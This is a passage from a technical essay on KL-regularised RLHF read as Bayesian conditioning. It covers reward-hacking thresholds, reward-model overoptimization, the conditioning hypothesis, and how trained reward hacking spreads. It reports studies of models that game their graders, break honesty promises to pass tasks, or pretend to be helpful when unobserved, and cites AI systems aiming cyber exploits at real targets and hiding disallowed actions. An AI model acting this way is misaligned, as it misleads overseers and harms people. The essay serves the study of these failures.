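The high scores are weaker evidence, since picking the best of 15 attempts would help under any theory of what training does. Power sampling's scores also don't show that GRPO produces a power distribution, because two very different distributions can have the same accuracy. Karan and Du found that GRPO's outputs were more tightly concentrated among the base model's most likely texts than power sampling's were. A mismatch between GRPO's outputs and a power distribution wouldn't count against the theory, because GRPO's reward was correctness, not log probability.

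Best-of-16 with the answer key samples exactly from a tilted distribution for each problem, so it allows a more informative comparison with the correct target. On 120 AIME problems, the base model of Zhang and colleagues had a pass@16 of 30%, so this method would be right 30% of the time. The GRPO model was right 19.3% of the time on a single attempt. But best-of-16 uses the answer key for the problem being solved, while the GRPO model has to rely on what it learned from other problems.

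## What does the framing explain about reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a chatbot might pad its answers because its reward model was trained on data in which the longer answer was usually better. Hacking requires a flawed reward, whereas text can lose variety and fluency even under a perfect one. In the Bayesian reading, a flawed reward is faulty evidence, and β determines how much weight that evidence gets relative to the prior.

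### An exploit with a prior of one in a million

Suppose the base model writes a particular piece of nonsense once in a million replies. By mistake, the reward model scores it 1 point above every other reply, and all the others score the same. The tilted distribution multiplies the odds of the nonsense by exp(1/β):

| β | exp(1/β) | Share of the target that is nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.01% |
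| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2% |
| 0.072 | about 1 million | about half |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

At β = 0.05, the nonsense outweighs everything else by about 485 to 1. The two sides balance when exp(1/β) equals one million, so the threshold is

β = 1/ln(10⁶) ≈ 0.072

An exploit with prior probability q and reward advantage Δ gets most of the tuned policy's probability once β falls below about Δ/ln(1/q). Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of q, making an exploit much rarer lowers it only modestly. With Δ = 1, an exploit with a prior of one in a trillion still has a threshold of β = 0.036.

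The imaginary listener from the discussion of optimality variables helps explain what went wrong. At β = 0.05, the listener always nods at the nonsense and nods at any other reply with probability exp(−20), or about 2 in a billion. Given a nod, it follows correctly from Bayes' rule that the reply was almost certainly the nonsense. The mistake is in the likelihood, which makes a 1-point difference in score near-certain proof. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted labelers' choices only about 72% of the time, which doesn't justify that much confidence. If every reply had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nod, the nonsense could make up no more than about 0.1% of the posterior.

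Below the threshold, the optimal policy itself hacks the reward. A better optimiser would only bring the trained policy closer to that optimum, and even exact sampling from the target distribution would produce nonsense. Korbak and colleagues distinguish modelling, which defines the target distribution, from inference, which approximates it. In their terms, this is a failure of modelling rather than inference.

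Imperfect training can hide the problem. If a run samples 100,000 replies from the base model, there is a 90% chance that the nonsense never appears and so is never reinforced. This protection weakens as runs get longer, and it fails when training can reach the exploit gradually through milder versions, as when slightly longer answers score slightly better.

### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

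*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported the square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained. The paper derives the pattern from an approximation that holds for small changes to the policy, and infers that most of the training stayed within that range. If rewards are normally distributed, the tilted distribution gives the same law for large changes too.

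Suppose that, for replies from the base model, the reward has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Tilting multiplies this curve by exp(r/β), and completing the square gives

exp( −(r − m)²/(2σ²) ) · exp( r/β ) ∝ exp( −(r − m − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) )

The result is the same bell curve moved to the right by σ²/β. The KL divergence between two normal curves of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². (The divergence between the two distributions over replies is the same, because tilting doesn't change the relative probabilities of replies with equal rewards.) So

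gain = σ²/β and KL = σ²/(2β²)

and eliminating β gives

gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

If σ differs between prompts, the law still holds for the averages, with the mean of σ² in place of σ². No policy can gain more at the same KL, because the tilted distribution has the highest reward for a given KL. This agrees with a guess in the 2022 paper that the straight line might be an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

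The law's weak point is its assumption that the curve stays normal far into the tail. At 10 nats, it predicts a gain of about 4.5 standard deviations, so the average reply would have to score higher than all but about four in a million of the base model's replies. A few thousand samples can't show whether the curve is still normal that far out. The law must also fail eventually for any reward with a ceiling. With a verifier, for example, the gain can't exceed the base model's failure rate. Finally, the law describes exact optima, and a real run may use more KL than it needs for the same gain.

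The normal case also gives a baseline for how much damage reward errors do. Suppose the measured reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. Tilting raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. If the variances are equal, half of the measured gain is real, however small β gets. Average quality therefore rises by less than the measured reward, but it never falls.

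### Measuring true reward during training

In practice, replies do get worse. Testing this with people is expensive because they have to judge replies throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a model. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of replies and used most of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

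The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fit the gold score as a function of the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Their constants depend on the method and the proxy.

| Method | Gold score above the start | Peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d · (a − b · d) | d = a/(2b) | 4 times the KL at the peak |
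| Reinforcement learning | d · (a − b · ln d) | d = exp(a/b − 1) | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The last two columns follow from the formulas. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The proxy score was harder to fit. It eventually grew roughly linearly with d, as the square-root law predicts, but a straight line fit the whole curve poorly.

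Independent normal errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues call the effect of such errors "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They attribute the fall mainly to "extremal Goodhart", in which optimisation produces replies unlike any in the proxy's training data and the proxy's scores stop tracking quality. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which fits this explanation, since they should generalise better.

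A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian reading might explain this. On that view, a larger policy starts from a better model of human demonstrations but is updated on the same evidence.

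Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement learning runs without an explicit KL penalty. When they added one and varied its weight, the gold score at a given KL did not measurably improve. The penalty raised the proxy score at that KL and made training settle earlier, so it affected true quality like early stopping. They warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO's limit on each update was also already slowing the policy's drift from its starting point.

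This finding is consistent with the theorem, under which the tilted distribution has the highest *measured* reward for its KL. The penalty did increase measured reward, but the theorem doesn't establish how much of that increase reflects real improvement.

KL is also a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimised. Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-n at a far higher KL, although the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without affecting how likely hacking is.

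Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still declined.

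### When the errors have heavy tails

The bell curve has a thin tail, so very large errors are extremely rare. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base model's rewards have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

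The proof picks a high score t and makes replies above it just common enough to raise the average by a fixed amount. As t grows, the policy needs such replies less and less often. Suppose the chance that a base model reply scores above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, base model | Chance of exceeding t, policy | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
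| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

If the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a policy would gain only 0.02 at 0.0003 nats. If the huge scores are errors, the second policy is no better than the base model, because it behaves exactly like the base model except in one reply in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The tilted distribution doesn't exist in this case, because the sum Z is infinite at every β.

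Reassuringly, they also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β shrinks. The result can fail without independence. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad replies, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for replies within one standard deviation of average. The highest scores then come almost entirely from ordinary replies that the reward model happens to overrate, so selecting harder on the score never raises true quality much above 1.

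Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, including one on 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model scored highly, but those they found were so unlikely under the chat model that using the best of them for 1% of replies would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out something worse.

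Since Gao and colleagues still saw quality fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A cap on the reward removes the catastrophic case, but it can introduce other errors. For example, capped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. A cap also doesn't prevent ordinary hacking, such as the one-in-a-million exploit, which had an advantage of just 1 point.

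### When the prior permits what people would avoid

Flaws in the reward would matter less if the base model assigned zero probability to bad outputs. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model trained to predict people can't offer this protection, even if the people it imitates would never behave badly.

Keeping a policy close to a pretrained model doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the people the model imitates, partly because KL is asymmetric. Suppose a teacher never insults students, and a model that imitates the teacher does so 1% of the time. Training by prediction minimises the forward KL from the teacher to the model, which is only 0.01 nats here. But a policy identical to the model has zero KL from the model and infinite KL from the teacher, because it gives some probability to insults that the teacher would never say.

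The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the person's behaviour, and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. One such program imitates the person until some event first happens, then maximises the reward. It makes the same predictions as plain imitation until the event, so no amount of data from before then can distinguish the two. If the extra rule takes 20 bits, the predictor gives this program about a millionth of the weight of the plain version, and following it incurs a KL penalty of at most about 14 nats over the policy's whole lifetime. A real rule would be longer, since it has to include a search for high-reward actions. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

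No language model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, so the paper also includes an experiment with Mixtral, an open model. One copy played a student, and reinforcement learning trained a policy to play the teacher. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a sentiment classifier. Instead of a KL penalty, the experiment set a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats on the policy's total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation.

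With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which scored 0.5 out of 1, and short exchanges left room for more of these replies. The first few silences accounted for most of the KL. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it added little KL. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching above the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons, and above the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

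A policy that is 10 nats from the base model can routinely do something the base model would do roughly once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence. They advise developers to watch the total KL of a conversation, because a single change of course can add a lot to the total while the average per token still looks small. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent as in shorter ones.

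The experiment tests only part of the theory. The theorem requires the behaviour to be simple because it maximises reward, but the silence was simple for another reason. The researchers also discarded one of the four 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious prior. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the set contains the true model, which it does with high probability, the prior never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy that stays within a given KL limit of this prior therefore stays within the same limit of the person. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build this at the scale of a language model.

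### Chi-squared penalties

KL is a weak defence against the one-in-a-million exploit because it averages the *logarithm* of π/π0. A policy that always writes the nonsense makes it a million times more likely, but its KL is only 13.8 nats. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = E[ π(y)/π0(y) ] − 1

where the average is over the policy's outputs. For the same policy, this is 999,999.

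Chi-squared also has a direct connection to errors in the reward. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the policy's outputs is at most

√( (1 + χ²) · ε² )

In the exploit example, the reward model is wrong by 1 point on one reply in a million, so ε² is 10⁻⁶ and a test on ordinary replies would probably find no errors. The bound for the policy that always writes nonsense is √(10⁶ · 10⁻⁶), or 1 point, which equals the reward model's error on that policy's replies.

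*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in χPO, a variant of DPO. Its penalty adds half of χ² to the KL. At the optimum, an output's probability can grow by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward. Under KL alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). For the exploit at β = 0.05, the exact calculation gives a factor of about 18, so the nonsense would appear about 18 times in a million replies instead of almost every time.

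They compared χPO with DPO on summarisation, using a model with one billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With the usual settings (first row), the two methods' results are too close to tell apart, but a poor choice of β or too much training does less damage with χPO. This is partly expected, because the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO.

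Penalizing divergence from the base model also helps at sampling time. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows when the reward model is flawed. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose and then fell. Their alternative uses rejection sampling to apply a chi-squared penalty, and its accuracy did not fall as the number of samples grew. They also prove that any method that samples from the base model and scores the results falls short of a good policy by at least a quarter of √(C · ε²) in the worst case. Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's replies, and C is 1 plus the good policy's chi-squared divergence from the base model. Such methods can therefore safely find good replies only if the base model already produces them reasonably often.

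Ordinary RLHF can also use the χ² penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) estimates χ² from the probability ratios of sampled replies and adds the estimate to PPO's loss.

The drawback is that the chi-squared penalty limits rare successes as much as rare exploits. If the base model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, training with the penalty at β = 0.05 would also raise that to only 18 in a million. This caution makes sense when the reward model is unreliable, but it prevents a large improvement when a program can check the proof.

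### Rewards that allow for doubt

Another approach is to lower the reward where it is uncertain. The simplest version trains several reward models and uses the lowest of their scores, or subtracts a penalty when they disagree. If only one model in five overrates the exploit, the lowest score comes from another model. In Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy setup, ensembles of this kind reduce overoptimisation even when a quarter of the training labels are wrong. They can't correct a flaw that all the models share, such as a bias toward long answers learned from the labelers.

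Conditioning on O = 1 doesn't produce this caution by itself. Suppose the reward for a reply is uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean r̂ and standard deviation s. Averaging the likelihood over the uncertainty has the same effect as using the reward

r̂ + s²/(2β)

which *raises* the score of uncertain replies. At β = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.9 points. K-learning uses a bonus of this kind on purpose, to encourage exploration. But a frozen reward model never finds out that it was wrong, so here the bonus simply attracts the policy to its errors. Caution has to come from a separate decision to subtract something for uncertainty.

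If people judge the policy's latest replies and a new reward model is trained on those judgments, its training data can include exploits of the old reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · ln k to the final gold score. The estimate assumes that a and b stay constant and that the distances from each round add up, which they did not test.

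### Long runs with a correct verifier

A KL penalty can also fail when the reward is accurate. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied long training runs on math problems with verifiable answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint with a KL penalty, using the same checkpoint as the reference policy.

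Without a KL penalty, accuracy on AIME began to fall immediately, while the reward on the training problems kept rising. Penalties with β between 0.001 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. At β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. Huang, Wu and colleagues distinguish this failure from reward hacking caused by a faulty proxy, because the verifier applied the same standard to both sets of problems. The policy had learned habits that worked on the training problems but didn't carry over to new ones.

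They blame the reverse KL for letting the policy drop valid solutions. Their evidence is that a larger β greatly reduced the reverse KL from the reference policy but reduced the forward KL much less. But a gap between the two can arise without collapse. If the reference policy solves a problem 37% of the time, the exact optimal policy at β = 0.1 has a reverse KL of 1.0 nats and a forward KL of 5.3 nats, only because it almost never gives wrong answers.

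Their method, ARMOR, drops the penalty. It adds a correct answer from the reference policy to every group of sampled answers, optimises a mixture of the two policies, and periodically updates the reference. Two hundred further training steps raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.1% to 43.0%. The researchers used that test to choose which version to report, so the rise from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME 2025 is better evidence. In their ablations, the added correct answers were what prevented the collapse.

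## Does the framing predict behaviour on prompts outside training?

The formula for the tilted distribution applies to one prompt at a time, and training measures reward and KL divergence only on the prompts it uses. With the prompts written out, the objective is

J(π) = Σ D(x) · [ E[r(x, y)] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π0(· | x) ) ]

where the sum runs over prompts and D(x) is how often prompt x comes up in training. If a prompt never comes up, D(x) is zero, and nothing the policy does on that prompt affects J.

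Suppose developers train a model only on requests for bakery names, and a user then asks it to name a café. One policy might answer exactly as the base model would, and another might write gibberish. If both match the tilted distribution on bakery requests, both are optimal under the training objective. A low KL divergence during training doesn't rule out the gibberish, because it is averaged only over bakery requests.

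If a policy stored a separate table of probabilities for each prompt, training it on bakery names would never change its café names. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so the same training probably changes its café names too. Fine-tuning is useful because changes carry over in this way, since most users' prompts never appear in training. But how a change carries over depends on the network and the optimiser, which the theorem doesn't cover, so predicting it requires a further hypothesis about how networks generalise.

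### The conditioning hypothesis

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose one such hypothesis. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor that infers what situation probably produced a text and then predicts how the text continues. A prompt conditions this predictor, and fine-tuning with a KL penalty might do the same. The fine-tuned model would still predict text, but as if it were also conditioned on a statement like "this is a very helpful AI". They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Unlike the theorem, it makes a prediction for every prompt. On the café request, the model would write what the base model predicts a very helpful AI would write.

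Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether the conditioning hypothesis describes real models. Training might instead produce an agent that pursues its own goals. They count the result of Korbak and colleagues as evidence for the hypothesis, and mode collapse as a sign that real training departs from it.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it can be hard to tell what the model has been conditioned on. The condition is obvious for some rewards, such as when a model generates camera images and gets a reward of 1 whenever a cat is in the frame. But if people rate the images for beauty, high ratings are consistent with either a more beautiful world or a photographer who flatters the raters. Similarly, high ratings for helpfulness are consistent with either a helpful AI or one that is pretending to be helpful.

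Conditioning on rewarded text doesn't change the relative odds of two explanations that predict that text equally well. Suppose the base model assigns a 19% probability to the assistant being sincerely helpful, 1% to it pretending to be, and 80% to it being unhelpful. If the reward rules out unhelpful assistants, the probabilities become 95% sincere and 5% pretending. The ratio stays at 19 to 1 at every β, however many such prompts the training uses. The two explanations predict different behaviour only on prompts where a pretender would act differently, such as one that suggests nobody is checking.

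Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, as in the earlier inoffensiveness example. This would help with the beauty ratings, but it would not expose a pretender whose outputs all have the property.

Commenters on the blog version of Korbak and colleagues' argument disagreed about how much the conditioning view matters. One considered it very important that RLHF produce a conditional of the original model, because they wanted a good predictor and thought the feedback should only select what it predicts. Another valued the KL penalty for more practical benefits that don't depend on the conditioning hypothesis. It keeps the policy exploring and prevents it from changing faster than the reward model can follow.

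### When reward hacking spreads

Researchers often cite a 2025 Anthropic study as evidence that training on one narrow behaviour can change others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites it for the finding that training on overt reward hacking increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. The paper also cites it for a partial remedy, inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as permitted.

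The conditioning hypothesis can explain both findings. Suppose the base model has learned about two kinds of programmer: 99% are conscientious and never lie about their work, and 1% are cheats who lie about it half the time. Suppose also that a task is so hard that only an exploit passes the tests. Rewarding a pass then amounts to observing that the programmer used the exploit.

| | Prompt doesn't mention the exploit | Prompt permits the exploit |
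|---|---|---|
| Conscientious programmers who use it | 0.1% | 50% |
| Cheats who use it | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that the author is a cheat, given the exploit | 83% | 1% |
| Expected rate of lying on other tasks | 42% | 0.5% |

The rewarded code is identical in both columns, but with permission it reveals nothing about who wrote it.

These numbers come from applying Bayes' rule to an imaginary population, and other explanations fit the same findings. A network might learn a general tendency to cheat that is active only when the prompt contains the permission, which would also reduce misbehaviour on ordinary prompts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* offers a more mechanical version of the character explanation. The post describes motivations as internal features that a model uses to simulate a persona, and suggests that training reinforces them along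 with the output. Two runs that reward identical code could then strengthen different motivations, depending on which ones were active when the model wrote it.

Inoculation also doesn't always work. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it still led to undesirable generalisation.

### Reward-seeking in o3

Højmark and colleagues looked for a more specific change. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intended, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

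The researchers got around this by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents had the preferences swapped. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows which authority the model follows. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right one each time.

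They then applied it to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training. In one test, the model must either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
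| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The trend also appeared with preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so better absorption of the documents doesn't fully explain the trend. Separately, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to hack rewards raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

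If a grader-follower and a sincere assistant had earned the same reward on every training prompt, conditioning would have left their relative probability unchanged. The rise therefore suggests that following the grader earned more reward on at least some prompts, or that training does something other than conditioning. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also tested only coding environments, where a model trained heavily on code is most likely to have learned about graders, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested.

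The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the comparison on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence about o3, but it is evidence that verifiable rewards don't automatically produce reward-seekers.

### Traits that rise with reward

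Part of the talk about traits does follow from the mathematics. Let t(y) be 1 if an output has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) be the factor by which the tilt multiplies the output's probability before rescaling. The share of outputs with the trait then changes by

Cov(t, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are both over the base model's outputs. This is the simplest form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, with w as fitness.

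Two of the bakery names, "Flour Power" and "Rye Smile", are puns. The base model produces a pun 10% of the time, while the target does so 18% of the time at β = 1 and 67% at β = 0.25. The puns happen to score well, though the reward might have nothing to do with puns.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect under GRPO. In a simulation with a separate probability for every output, the reward depended on a hidden quality, and the researchers varied how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with that quality. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively. A trait that no output displayed could not change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures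 make a trait more common.

On the training prompts, the Bayesian framing only redescribes the effect of training. Suppose training makes puns more common on those prompts, none of which ask for café names. To conclude that the model's café names will also contain more puns, one has to assume that the same internal mechanism produces puns in both cases.

If a trait relies on the same internal mechanisms across prompts, the variety of the training prompts should matter. Training reinforces a trick that works in one environment only when it includes that environment, but it can reinforce a general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards, in all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a low starting probability if training is diverse enough. The theorem alone doesn't imply this effect, because the exact optimum for one prompt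 doesn't depend on the other prompts in the training set.

Desirable traits can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, in areas including health and education. Their paper, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, reports improvements across dozens of benchmarks, with gains that extended beyond the training areas and held up under adversarial pressure. But alignment training doesn't reach every situation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents don't show how far the training usually carries over.

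The conditioning hypothesis can explain broad change as a shift towards "this is an honest AI" and narrow change as a shift towards "this is an AI that is honest when the subject is ethics". It predicts neither unless someone estimates beforehand how probable each character is under the base model. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests replacing the usual vocabulary with "cognitive patterns", which are computations that particular contexts can activate and that selection makes more or less influential. In those terms, narrow change needs no special explanation, since training may strengthen a pattern that only some contexts activate.

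### Observations that would separate the accounts

The theorem and the character story can make different predictions even on the training prompts. In the theorem, the posterior for each prompt depends only on that prompt's reward. If a single character were behind every reply, the evidence from all the prompts would be pooled. In the programmer example, one exploit makes the author about five times as likely to be a cheat as to be conscientious, and exploits on two separate tasks raise that ratio to about 2,500 to 1. Pooling would therefore shift the model toward the way cheats write, even among solutions that earn the same reward, whereas the exact optimum keeps the base model's proportions among those solutions. Researchers could test this by comparing passing solutions from the base model and the trained one. Ordinary mode collapse also changes the proportions, so the evidence of pooling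 would be a consistent shift toward one kind of author across many prompts and several runs.

Another test changes the prior and keeps the reward fixed. Before reinforcement learning, researchers could train one copy of a base model on documents in which programmers who exploit tests are malicious, and another on documents in which they are harmless corner-cutters. If the conditioning account is right, learning to exploit tests should lead to much more misbehaviour of other kinds in the first copy. If reinforcement learning only strengthens a narrow habit of exploiting tests, the documents should make little difference.

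Conditioning also limits how far the model can move on a new prompt. If the base model gives a character a probability of 1% on that prompt, conditioning on the character produces a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats, for the same reason as with the filtered model. A divergence of 30 nats would require a character to which the base model gives a probability below one in ten trillion. This would make an ordinary "helpful assistant" an implausible explanation, though it wouldn't refute the conditioning hypothesis.

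For inoculation prompting, the informative experiment is to add the permission to exploit tests to prompts about unrelated tasks. The model should stay honest on those tasks if the permission worked because exploiting tests with permission isn't dishonest, but it should lie again if it had learned to behave like a cheat whenever it saw the permission.

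## Does the training code optimise the objective in the theorem?

The theorem assumes a policy trained from a known prior, at a chosen β, with exact gradients averaged over the policy's own outputs. Training code usually violates all of these assumptions, even when it includes a KL penalty.

### The prior is usually a fine-tuned model

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured drift from a supervised fine-tuned model, so that model replaces π0 as the prior in the tilted distribution. The prior therefore includes everything the model learned from human demonstrations.

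Suppose the people who wrote the demonstrations liked puns, so that supervised training raised "Rye Smile" from 1% to 10% and lowered "The Bakery" from 60% to 30%. With the same rewards as before and β = 1, the target would make "Rye Smile" about 2.5 times as likely as "The Bakery". With the original base model as the prior, "The Bakery" was eight times as likely as "Rye Smile".

Ouyang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests. They fixed most of this by adding a second term to the objective:

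J(π) + γ · E[ ln π(x) ]

where x is text from GPT-3's pretraining data. This term is ordinary next-token training, and maximising it minimises the forward KL from the pretraining data to the policy. It should barely change the target for customers' prompts, because few pretraining documents resemble them. Instead, it constrains the policy on other kinds of text, where the KL penalty measures nothing.

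Training used a γ of 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored on two reading comprehension tests when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Model | SQuADv2 | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.8 | 35.3 |
| Supervised model | 65.9 | 35.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no pretraining term | 52.0 | 27.8 |
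| Reinforcement learning with pretraining term | 69.9 | 33.3 |

A stronger KL penalty did not have the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the original GPT-3 as the reference policy and raised β as high as 2, a hundred times their usual value. The model's scores on both tests still fell, and its reward dropped significantly. This is consistent with the theorem, because the scores fell on prompts outside training.

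### Published values of β

The table includes two reports not yet discussed. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a family of open chat models from Meta. *Euston* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, using pairs of true and false statements, to resist mathematical sycophancy.

| Source | β | Reward scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | Log odds of a labeler's preference, shifted so that human demonstrations average 0 |
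| *Llama 2*, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | Reward model scores, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 |
| *Llama 2*, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | The same |
| *Tulu 3*, on GSM8K | 0.1 to 0.001 | 10 for a correct answer |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Rule-based rewards, divided by their standard deviation within each group |
| *Euston* | 0.001 | Binary reward, normalised within each group |

We can't compare these numbers directly, because only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum. If a reward model's raw scores have a standard deviation of 2, the rescaling in *Llama 2* halves every difference in reward, so a β of 0.01 after rescaling is equivalent to 0.02 before it. Without knowing the spread of the raw scores, we can't tell whether Llama 2 or InstructGPT had the stronger penalty.

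With GRPO, the comparison fails even between two prompts in the same run. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which has the same effect as multiplying β by it. If a verifier accepts half of the answers to a problem, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a coefficient of 0.001 acts like a β of 0.0005 on the 0-to-1 scale. If it accepts one answer in a hundred, the same coefficient acts like a β of 0.0001. These effective values change during training as the policy's success rates change.

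Values this small imply extremely sharp target distributions, as in the earlier example of a three-to-one preference at β = 0.05. InstructGPT trained for only 500 batches, and Llama 2 for 200 to 400 with early stopping, so the final policies probably also depended heavily on when training stopped.

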